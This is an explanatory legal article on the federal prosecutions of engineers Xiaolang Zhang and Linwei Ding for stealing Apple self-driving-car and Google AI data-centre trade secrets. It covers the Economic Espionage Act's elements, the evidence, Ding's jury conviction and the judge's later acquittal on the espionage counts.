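# Insider theft of AI trade secrets: the Linwei Ding and Xiaolang Zhang prosecutions

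## The two crimes and the two cases in outline

Xiaolang Zhang and Linwei Ding are engineers who stole trade secrets from their employers in California while preparing to work for Chinese ventures. Zhang worked on Apple's self-driving-car project and took files in 2018, shortly before leaving for a Chinese maker of electric cars. Ding wrote software for Google's AI data centres and copied files about them in 2022 and 2023, while he was discussing a senior post at one Chinese start-up and beginning to found another. As of December 2026, Zhang's prosecution is over and Ding's is still open. Zhang pleaded guilty, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of theft of trade secrets and economic espionage. In August the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he intended to benefit the Chinese government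 or knew that he would, and both sides have appealed.

Congress created both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Theft of trade secrets covers taking a trade secret for anyone's commercial gain, while economic espionage covers taking one to benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it. The secret usually belongs to a company in both crimes. Despite its name, economic espionage does not require classified information or state secrets.

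### What counts as a trade secret

Section 1839 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret. Almost any business, scientific or engineering information can qualify, in any form from a printed plan to computer code, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering and independent invention, but not theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy.

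Which measures are reasonable depends on the circumstances. An owner would ordinarily limit access to the information and tell employees that it is confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a legal overview written for Congress. In one of its examples, a 2013 appeal over tyre-making machines, Goodyear had fenced its factory, put visitors through a checkpoint, and made them sign confidentiality agreements and promise not to take photographs. The court held that a jury could find those measures reasonable, and added that a company need not withhold information about its machines from employees who need them for their work. This matters for insiders such as Zhang and Ding, because an employer does not give up a trade secret by giving an engineer access to it.

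The value test depends on who else knows the information. Until 2016 the statute referred to information not generally known to "the public", which left room to argue that something every specialist knew was still a secret because laymen did not know it. Congress then replaced "the public" with people who can obtain economic value from the information. A method that is common knowledge among chip designers therefore fails the test, even if nobody else knows it. Because the value can be "actual or potential", a design for a product that nobody has yet sold can still qualify.

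Both cases went through the federal trial court for Northern California, which is under the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Ninth Circuit publishes model instructions for judges to read to juries. One of them, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, splits the statute's two tests into three parts by making actual secrecy a separate requirement. It also says that a novel compilation of public facts can be a trade secret, but that the skills and talents an employee develops at work are not. An engineer may therefore take his expertise to a competitor, but not his employer's confidential designs.

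### The two crimes side by side

Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The table lists the elements in sections 1832 and 1831 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, along with the Congressional Research Service's reading of them.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
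| State of mind about the benefit | The defendant intends it | The defendant intends it or knows it will follow |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic, tactical or reputational |
| Injury to the owner | The defendant intends it or knows it will follow | Not an element |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
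| Forbidden acts | Knowingly stealing, copying without permission, or receiving stolen secrets; attempt; conspiracy | The same |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

The $250,000 figure comes from the general federal statute on fines, because section 1832 only provides for a fine "under this title". The general statute also lets a judge impose a higher fine for either crime, up to twice the gain or loss that the offence caused. Congress raised the maximum for espionage from $500,000 to $5 million in 2013.

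Neither crime requires that the theft actually benefit anyone or harm the owner. A thief who means to enrich a competitor is guilty even if the competitor never opens the file, and prosecutors need not show that the owner lost money. For an attempt or a conspiracy, under the Ninth Circuit's *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, they need not prove that the information was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was.

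Courts disagree about how much a defendant must know about the information itself. The Justice Department says he must know it is proprietary, meaning that it belongs to someone else who has the exclusive right to it, but need not know the statutory definition or the particular security measures protecting it. A federal appeals court took much the same view in 2023. In a 2009 economic espionage case, a trial judge in California required proof that the defendant knew the information was a trade secret. The Justice Department objects to this stricter rule because companies often do not tell their staff everything they do to protect a secret, so a thief could plead ignorance of the precautions that make the information a trade secret in law.

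The foreign beneficiary sets economic espionage apart, and merely being a foreign company is not enough to qualify as one. A "foreign instrumentality" is a body "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government", and a "foreign agent" is a government's officer, employee or other representative. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* includes a comment, drawn from earlier cases, that judges should use the instruction where there is evidence of "foreign government sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity". Those words are not in the statute, and the instruction does not list such activity among the elements, but the comment suggests the kind of case the judges had in mind.

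Who stands to benefit can determine which crime has been committed, as an invented example shows. An engineer at an American battery maker copies a confidential file on a new cell coating to a personal account. She has accepted a job at a privately owned competitor abroad, plans to use the file there, and knows that this will hurt her employer. This is theft of trade secrets, which carries a maximum of 10 years in prison. Although the competitor is foreign, it is not economic espionage, because she neither intends nor expects any government to benefit.

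If her new employer is instead a laboratory owned by a foreign ministry, and she knows it, copying the same file is economic espionage, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that she meant to injure anyone or that the laboratory stood to make money. If they can also prove those things, they may charge her with both crimes for the same file.

Prosecutors charged Ding with both crimes. His case fell somewhere between the two versions of the example, because he was building a private start-up and also seeking support from Chinese state bodies.

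### The stages of a federal prosecution

Zhang's case began with a criminal complaint, NDTV reported. A complaint is a sworn accusation, usually from an investigating agent, on which officers can arrest a suspect before a grand jury has acted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018), FBI agents learned on 7 July 2018 that Zhang had bought a last-minute ticket to China, and they arrested him that day at San Jose airport, past the security checkpoint.

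An indictment is a formal charge. A grand jury, a panel of citizens who normally hear only the prosecution's evidence, votes on whether there is good enough reason to accuse someone, but does not decide guilt. Zhang was indicted five days after his arrest, whereas a grand jury indicted Ding under seal on 5 March 2024, and the authorities made the indictment public and arrested him the next day. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Indicts Chinese National for Stealing Google LLC Trade Secrets* (2024), a law firm's note, gives 6 March as the date of the unsealing.

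A superseding indictment is a new set of charges that replaces an earlier one in the same case. Prosecutors can seek one when they find more evidence or change their theory of the crime. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* confirms that Ding's first indictment had four counts, all of them theft. The department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* announced the espionage charges eleven months later, in February 2025. It listed seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft, and described seven categories of trade secrets. Some news reports wrongly date all 14 counts to 2024. Zhang never faced an espionage charge.

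Zhang pleaded not guilty in 2018 but changed his plea four years later and admitted a single count of theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). Alice Hearing's *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (2022) dates the guilty plea to 22 August 2022. The public record of his case is much thinner than Ding's because there was no trial, so his lawyers never tested the evidence before a jury.

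Ding went to trial, and the jury reached its verdict after 11 days. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reported that he was found guilty on all 14 counts.

A judge can overturn a guilty verdict through a judgment of acquittal, but only if no rational jury could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt on the evidence given. The judge must view that evidence in the light most favourable to the government and may not decide which witnesses to believe. Ding's lawyers asked for this ruling three weeks after the trial. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the seven theft convictions but acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts on 20 August 2026 (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

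The judge alone sets the sentence, up to the statutory maximum, after consulting the federal Sentencing Guidelines. Ding's seven remaining counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years, and he received a year less a day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). A sentence may also include restitution, which is paid to the victim, and supervised release, which is a period of monitoring after prison. Zhang received three years of supervised release, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024). The court told him to report to prison by 19 June 2024. If he did and served his full 120-day sentence, his supervision will last until about October 2027.

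An appeals court reviews the trial court's rulings for legal error and does not hear the witnesses again. The Constitution's bar on trying a person twice for the same crime usually stops prosecutors from appealing an acquittal. They can appeal this one because the jury had already convicted Ding, so if the Ninth Circuit disagrees with Judge Chhabria, it can restore the verdict without a second trial. The Justice Department is asking it to do that, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press story. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* noted that Ding is also appealing his theft conviction. The appeals could leave him with more or fewer convictions than he has now.

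In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Ding under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), which provides for US sanctions on foreigners involved in significant trade-secret theft. These sanctions are separate from the prosecution, and officials impose them on their own authority, without a jury. The official notice is *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from OFAC, the Treasury office that keeps the US sanctions lists.

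### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2018 | FBI agents arrest Zhang at San Jose airport | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 12 July 2018 | A grand jury indicts Zhang for theft of trade secrets | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 22 August 2022 | Zhang pleads guilty to one count | Alice Hearing; Bloomberg Law |
| 5 February 2024 | Judge Edward Davila sentences Zhang to 120 days in prison | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
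| 5 March 2024 | A grand jury indicts Ding on four counts of theft; his arrest follows on 6 March | U.S. Department of Justice; Arnold & Porter |
| February 2025 | A superseding indictment charges Ding with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 29 January 2026 | A jury convicts Ding on all 14 counts | U.S. Department of Justice |
| 20 August 2026 | Judge Chhabria acquits Ding of the seven espionage counts and upholds the seven theft counts | Reuters |
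| 1 September 2026 | Judge Chhabria sentences Ding to a year in prison less a day | Miller |
| By October 2026 | The Justice Department appeals the acquittal, and Ding appeals his conviction | ABC News; MLex |
| 19 October 2026 | The State Department sanctions five Chinese companies connected to Ding | ABC News; OFAC |

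## What Zhang and Ding took, and why it counted as theft

Both men were allowed to see the files they copied, but not to take them away. Zhang admitted that this was theft when he pleaded guilty. Because there was no trial, the fullest account of his case is still an FBI agent's sworn statement from 2018. Ding went to trial, where the government had to prove the theft to a jury.

### Zhang's circuit-board drawings

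Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 to work on its self-driving car, a project whose details the company had never made public. He designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Eric Proudfoot (2018) described how Zhang left. Zhang took paternity leave in April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother. Later in the meeting he said he planned to join XMotors, also known as Xpeng, an electric-car company in Guangzhou. The supervisor thought he was being evasive and called in Apple's security staff, who collected his work devices and shut off his access.

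Apple then reviewed Zhang's activity and found 3,390 rows of it in one confidential database for 28 and 29 April alone, compared with 1,484 for the nine months from July 2017 through March 2018. Camera footage showed him entering the project's software and hardware labs on the evening of Saturday 28 April, while he was still on leave, and leaving within an hour with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

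Apple interviewed Zhang again two days after he resigned. He first denied having been on the campus, but when Apple confronted him with the evidence, he admitted that he had been there and had copied project data to his wife's laptop. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a server from the hardware lab, though he said he took them before his leave. He said the hardware might help him in another job at Apple, where he had been negotiating a transfer, and that he wanted to study the data on his own. He fetched the laptop and the hardware in less than an hour.

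The laptop had a folder of about 40 gigabytes, and Apple's forensic staff judged roughly 60% of the data on the laptop "highly problematic". Fortune (2022) put the problematic data at 24 gigabytes, which is 60% of the folder's size. But Proudfoot applied the percentage to the whole laptop and didn't say how much data it held, so the true figure may be different.

The criminal charge rested on one file, a 25-page PDF of electrical schematics for a single circuit board. The file suited a prosecution because there was plain evidence that it was secret. A notice on the drawing identified it as Apple's property and prohibited copying or revealing it. Apple had admitted only about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 full-time employees to the project, each with a sponsor and a business reason, and only about 2,700 people could use any of the confidential databases. Zhang had signed an intellectual property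 agreement before he started, and in his first week he attended a secrecy training session that covered keeping project information from family members.

Proudfoot had less evidence of whom Zhang meant to benefit. He did not allege that Xpeng had asked for or received any of the files. He relied on the timing and on what Zhang told FBI agents in June 2018. Zhang said he had copied the files so that he could still use them after returning his work laptop. By then he was saying that he worked for Xpeng in California. This was enough for an arrest, but no jury decided whether it was enough to convict him, because he pleaded guilty under a sealed agreement.

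Accounts of Zhang's arrest at San Jose airport differ on whether his ticket to China was one-way, which would suggest more strongly that he was fleeing. Proudfoot swore that it was a round-trip ticket, and the U.S. Department of Justice repeated this when it announced the indictment. A return ticket does not prove that Zhang meant to come back, and he had told Apple that he planned to move his family to Guangzhou. The court released him three days after the arrest on a $300,000 bond, with a GPS monitor.

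Prosecutors later charged two more engineers over secrets from Apple's car project. The FBI arrested Jizhong Chen in January 2019, shortly before he was due to fly to China, and he pleaded not guilty. Weibao Wang flew to China in June 2018, on the night agents searched his home, and was still there when prosecutors unsealed an indictment against him in May 2023. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so Wang is unlikely to stand trial unless he leaves China.

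### What was in Ding's files

Training a large AI model takes far more calculation than one chip can do, so Google connects thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The chips sit in machines, which are stacked in racks and joined by a network. Layers of software divide the work among the chips and move data between them. Google uses two main kinds of chip: TPUs, which it designs itself, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company and installs in machines of its own design. It also designs a network card, called a SmartNIC, that moves data so that a server's main processor doesn't have to.

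Ding joined Google in 2019 and wrote software that helped GPUs run efficiently in these data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets he took into seven categories, with one theft count for each.

| Category | What the documents described | What that part does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions and internal specifications for the TPU's four main components | Performs the calculations, reads memory and exchanges data with other TPUs |
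| 2 | Design, performance and operation of TPU chips, machines and systems | Combines single chips into a larger computer |
| 3 | TPU software | Manages each chip, lets chips communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
| 4 | Design, performance and operation of Google's GPU machines and systems | Houses and connects the GPUs that Google buys |
| 5 | GPU software | Lets GPUs communicate and assigns groups of them to jobs |
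| 6 | A Google-designed chip component on the SmartNIC | Moves large amounts of data across the network with little delay |
| 7 | SmartNIC software | Runs Google's high-performance and cloud networking on the card |

These files explained how to build and operate the kind of computer on which Google trains Gemini, its main AI model. None of the categories covers a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone would need the weights to run the model, so nobody could have run Gemini from these files.

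Published figures for the size of the theft vary widely, mostly because people have counted different things. Ding copied 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The "more than 1,000" files in the indictment are the same documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) mistakenly gives the total as 14,000 files instead of pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. Those came to 2,425 pages, which the U.S. Department of Justice rounded to "more than two thousand" after the verdict. The trial therefore concerned roughly one in twelve of the documents Ding copied and a sixth of the pages.

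### Two start-ups in China

Ding uploaded the files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, while he was looking for a way to leave Google. In November 2023 he pitched his own company to investors at an event in Beijing, The Wire China (2026) reported from the trial. The messages shown to the jury began three years earlier, when he started corresponding with a recruiter in China. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience developing GPUs.

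In the spring of 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up then working on data security. They spoke by video in May. On 21 May Ding made his first upload, of 129 files. In June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the alleged trade secrets.

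That August, Yuan asked Ding whether he could brief Rongshu's software group on Google's internal library, and whether any confidentiality rules applied. According to The Wire China, Ding replied that the rules covered the documents but not a person's knowledge once they had left the job. The law draws a similar line between an employer's secrets and an engineer's own skill. But the reply hurt Ding because it shows that, while he was copying the documents, he understood they were confidential.

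After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Yuan and Ding planned a supercomputer for training large language models and set out to raise $5 million to $8 million. They called the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing". In April 2023 they met several leading Chinese investment firms, none of which invested. One of the firms, Sinovation Ventures, told the pair's consultants that it wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation. Prosecutors emphasized such requests because Ding was uploading a second batch of Google's documents at around the same time.

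Ding left Rongshu in late April and continued work on Zhisuan himself. By 30 May 2023 he was acting as its chief executive and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that invests in young companies. He did not incorporate Zhisuan until October. Its planned product was software for managing large clusters of AI chips, the same field he worked in at Google. MiraclePlus invested in exchange for 7% of the company. According to the prosecution, Ding got into the programme partly by deceit. He listed as a reference a Google vice-president who had never met him, and gave an email address for the vice-president that Ding himself controlled.

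After the Beijing event, he sent colleagues a document that referred to their experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

### How Google found out

Google did not notice a year of uploads while they were happening, even though its security looked thorough. It monitored and logged data transfers out of its network, used automated tools and human analysts to look for suspicious activity, and restricted access for employees travelling in China.

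The first alert came in early December 2023, seven months after the uploads had stopped, and concerned different files. Ding, who was in China, had sent 66 files to another personal account. Some held information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he might be changing jobs and hoping to recruit colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. Fuller closed the case after Ding signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public information from Google.

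Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. Google's second chance came on 29 December, when someone told its security staff about the presentation in Beijing. They locked his laptop remotely and searched his network activity logs, where they found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Building cameras had also recorded a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days in December when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so he would seem to be at work.

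Google's records had contained evidence of the theft for 19 months before anyone looked for it. Ding's own publicity exposed him. The delay is awkward for a company that has to show it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, but the law does not require those measures to work every time. Prosecutors later used the same records to date each upload.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. Eighteen officers and agents broke down the door, and two agents then questioned him in a car without the required warning about his rights to silence and a lawyer. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded what Ding had told the agents, but allowed the evidence from his devices because he had given up the passwords voluntarily (*Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*, 2025). A week after the search, the agents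 obtained a warrant for the cloud accounts and found the files still there, despite the statement Ding had signed.

### Whether the files were trade secrets

Ding's lawyers did not deny that he had copied the documents or started a company. They argued that he had broken his employer's rules but not the law. "You can be a bad employee," Lora Krsulich told the jurors in her opening statement. "That is not a crime." She described the files as notes Ding kept to help him remember his work.

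Breaking an employment contract is not a federal crime, but Ding's contract helped the prosecution. He had agreed in writing to hold Google's confidential information in strict confidence, to use it only for Google's benefit and to keep no copies after he left. Google could cite the agreement as one of its protective measures, and prosecutors could use it to show that he had no authority to store the files in a private account.

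The defence's best argument that the documents were not trade secrets concerned access. Grant Fondo said in closing that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and he said nobody seemed to know how the labelling system worked. Krsulich had mentioned a cartoon marked "Confidential". This is hard to reconcile with prosecutors' claim in the indictment that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose duties related to them. Zhang would have had a much weaker argument, because Apple had limited access to its car databases to about 2,700 people. Still, wide access within Google did not make the documents available to competitors, and Google's employees had all signed confidentiality agreements.

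Ding's lawyers also said that Google had already published some of the technology in its patents. Anything a patent discloses is public and cannot be a trade secret. But a patent need not include every specification or performance figure an engineer would want, and the categories in the indictment cover such details. The argument could therefore succeed for some documents without defeating the whole case. The judge had the jury mark on its verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding stole, so jurors could reject some and still convict on others.

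Krsulich compared the files to one piece of a complex puzzle. She argued that the value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent on its data centres, and that merely knowing how they worked was worth little. The government's expert witnesses testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a computer that Google had taken more than ten years to develop. The experts had the stronger argument, because a trade secret needs only potential value. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-timer, so it may never have been able to exploit the files, but that bears only on how much harm Ding could do.

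Fondo finally argued that Ding had done nothing with the documents: "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." The prosecution offered no evidence that Ding had sent the charged documents to anyone. But the crime does not require use, so the argument could succeed only by casting doubt on Ding's intent.

Assistant US Attorney Molly Priedeman answered with a timeline. Ding had copied documents while he looked for work in China, and copied more when investors asked for technical detail. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, which suggests he meant to use them. His boasts to investors are weaker evidence than they look, since an engineer who had helped build Google's system could honestly offer to build another from what he knew, but Ding had also kept the documents.

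### The verdict and the challenge to it

The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of 28 January 2026 and convicted Ding on every count the next day, after about three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). That averages less than two minutes for each of the 105 documents. The jurors evidently did not find the case close, but we can infer little from the quick verdict about how they weighed the more doubtful documents.

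Ding asked Judge Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial, arguing in part that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. The judge rejected that argument in June (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, writing that the government had presented "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the files (quoted in MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*).

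The judge put off the espionage counts because he was unsure when the crime had ended. Prosecutors wanted to treat the download of December 2023 as part of the same theft. At a hearing in May, the judge had said he did not understand how moving files that Ding had "already stole" to a different medium could be stealing them. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he raised the point again in June, saying that the theft was complete by April 2023. The date made little difference to the theft counts, since Ding was already pursuing his own business by then. It mattered more to the espionage counts because most of the evidence connecting him to Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn.

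## Whether Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government

The seven espionage counts covered the same categories of documents as the seven theft counts, but they required prosecutors to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled, or knew that he would. Judge Chhabria had doubts about this in 2025, but he refused to dismiss the counts before trial. He let a jury decide the question in January 2026, and seven months later he ruled that no rational jury could have found such intent or knowledge proved.

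### The 2025 ruling

At a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But in June he rejected all three of Ding's arguments for dismissal.

Ding argued that economic "espionage" requires a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. The Ninth Circuit's comment on its model jury instruction gave the argument some support, since it uses much the same words. Chhabria answered that section 1831 contains no such requirement and that the word "espionage" in its title does not add one (Courthouse News, *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, 2025). A thief can therefore commit the crime by acting on his own to benefit a foreign government that does not know about him.

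Ding also argued that he could be guilty of espionage only if he had disclosed the secrets to someone. Chhabria held that it was enough for Ding to intend or know that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. He read "benefit" broadly, to include a strategic or reputational gain, because Congress required an economic benefit in the section on theft but not in the section on espionage.

Finally, Ding argued that the indictment did not properly allege that he meant to benefit the government. Chhabria accepted one of the prosecution's theories, which relied on an internal Zhisuan memo about selling services to public universities and city governments. He was much less sure of the theories that Ding knew about China's AI policies and wanted to help the country meet its goals. It seemed "dubious" to him that Ding meant to benefit the government rather than himself "through an opportunity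 PRC was providing". He wrote that to succeed on those theories, prosecutors would have to prove a benefit to the government, "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests".

A judge deciding whether to dismiss an indictment assumes that its allegations are true. Ding's indictment had survived on that assumption, but prosecutors still had to prove what he was thinking and when.

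### The evidence of a link to the state

The dates turned out to matter more than anything else in this evidence.

| Date | What Ding did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploads the documents while dealing with Rongshu, a private start-up, and later with investment firms | The Wire China |
| Early November 2023 | Reports that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, will co-invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan; the next day, meets officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing | The Wire China |
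| 17 November 2023 | Sends colleagues slides that cite Chinese state policy on AI | Department of Justice |
| 24 November 2023 | Lists several state bodies as prospective customers in his pitch in Beijing | The Wire China |
| Early December 2023 | Applies to a talent programme in Shanghai | The Wire China |
| 14 December 2023 | An internal Zhisuan memo describes plans to serve government agencies and universities | Department of Justice |
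| Later in December 2023 | Downloads the stolen documents to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning | U.S. Department of Justice |

In the slides, Ding cited a 2017 notice from the State Council, China's cabinet, which called for high-performance computing infrastructure. He also quoted rules on generative AI that encourage independent innovation in chips and software. The slides are weak evidence that he wanted to serve the government, because they also went to potential investors, and any founder might cite government policy to persuade investors that a market will grow.

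Ding's talent-programme application is more direct evidence. The programme, run by Shanghai's Xuhui district, was a Chinese government scheme that offered money or support to people who brought skills and research to China. Ding wrote that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" that matched the international level. But he was asking for support, so he had a reason to write this whether or not he cared about helping China.

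The best evidence concerned Ding's prospective customers, who included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a think tank belonging to the industry ministry. Zhisuan had also agreed to apply jointly with a research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology, in Sichuan, for national and provincial research projects. After the verdict, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that Ding had intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom chips. It did not name the entities in the announcement.

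Prosecutors also questioned a foreign policy expert at trial to show that AI was a major priority for the Chinese government, Law360 reported. This testimony could not establish Ding's own intent. He showed little patriotism in the messages in evidence. When an employee compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, the rocket scientist who left America for China in the 1950s, Ding replied, "Haha let's stop this topic right here."

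"It is not a crime to want to help China succeed," the prosecutor Casey Boome told the jury, according to The Wire China. Boome said the crime was to take someone else's technology, "build a business and then offer to help a foreign government" build the same thing. That summarized the evidence fairly, but it put the offer after the theft. The indictment had the same problem, because the slides, the application and the memo that prosecutors listed under Ding's intent to benefit the government all dated from more than six months after his last upload.

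### The acquittal of August 2026

Chhabria worked through the problem with the lawyers at hearings in May and June 2026. His reasoning rests on four premises:

1. The intent to benefit the government must accompany the theft.
2. The theft that prosecutors argued to the jury ran from May 2022 to April 2023.
3. The evidence of dealings with the state comes from September to December 2023.
4. Prosecutors did not present the December 2023 download to the jury as a theft.

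Criminal law ordinarily requires intent at the time of the theft. An engineer who copies a file in March to start a company, and decides in October to sell to a ministry, did not steal the file for the ministry. Prosecutors could therefore defend the verdict by arguing either that the theft took place in December 2023, when Ding was courting state bodies, or that he already intended to benefit the Chinese government during the months when he was uploading files.

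In May the prosecutor Roland Chang called the uploads and the December download "two separate instances of the same crime", Courthouse News reported. Chhabria accepted that each upload could be a separate theft, since Ding took different information each time, but not that the download was another. In June another prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, argued that the uploads and the download were different means of committing one crime, in a "continuing course of conduct", but Chhabria remained unconvinced.

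Section 1831 helps prosecutors somewhat here because, besides theft, it forbids downloading a trade secret without authorization and possessing one that the defendant knows to be stolen. The indictment cited all of these provisions. On that reading, Ding could have committed economic espionage in December 2023 without stealing anything new.

A court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory that the jury never had to consider. Prosecutors had told the jurors that Ding's copying ended in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Government. The jurors knew about the download, but Chhabria said in June that he did not expect prosecutors to convince him they had presented it as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences". The government seems to have lost on this point because of how it argued the case, a mistake that future prosecutors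 could avoid.

Prosecutors also argued that the jury could infer Ding's earlier intent from what he did later. In May, Boome said it would be "remarkable" to hold that no rational juror could think Ding had planned his later actions months in advance. Chhabria called this "too great a leap". In June, Boome said a jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. Chhabria, who by then was calling the government's position a "real stretch", replied that he could hardly infer an intent in April from conduct in September or October, Courthouse News reported.

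The government's argument is reasonable in principle, because juries often infer intent from later conduct, but it is weak on these facts, especially for 2022. Ding was then discussing a job with Rongshu, and he and its chairman, Yuan Ye, did not plan their supercomputer until after November 2022. He can hardly have planned in May 2022 to make Zhisuan succeed by working with the government.

The argument is stronger for the uploads of spring 2023, when the supercomputer plan existed, because someone planning to build very large computers in China might well expect state customers. But the investors Ding and Yuan met that April were investment firms such as IDG Capital and Sequoia Capital China, and the prosecution's known evidence includes no approach to a state body during those months. The jury would have had to assume that anyone starting such a business in China has the government in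 mind. That assumption is close to the theory Chhabria had warned about in 2025, when he distinguished the government from the country.

Boome said prosecutors had made this argument to the jury, while the defence said they never had, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer's economic espionage conviction debated again by US judge*.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of the espionage counts on 20 August. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the case "the rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without sufficient evidence of one element. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in it, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).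 Neither finding would have been enough for an acquittal, since under Chhabria's 2025 ruling the crime requires neither state involvement nor disclosure. But colleagues with government ties, or a plan to hand over files, would have been the easiest way to prove early intent.

News reports have been imprecise on this point. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* attributed the acquittal to prosecutors' failure to prove that Ding "was working for China", which they did not have to prove. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* similarly described the missing element as intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

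Law360 also quoted the judge's phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and applied it to the theft. That description partly explains the ruling, because someone improvising is less likely to have been following a plan since May 2022. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) likewise wrote in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude, as well as timing, can undermine proof of intent. A competent thief with the same motives might have left prosecutors better evidence of a plan.

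### Making money from a government

Chhabria also wrote that the evidence "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding had developed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria distinguished this from an intent to benefit that government, so his objection would apply even if the dates had matched.

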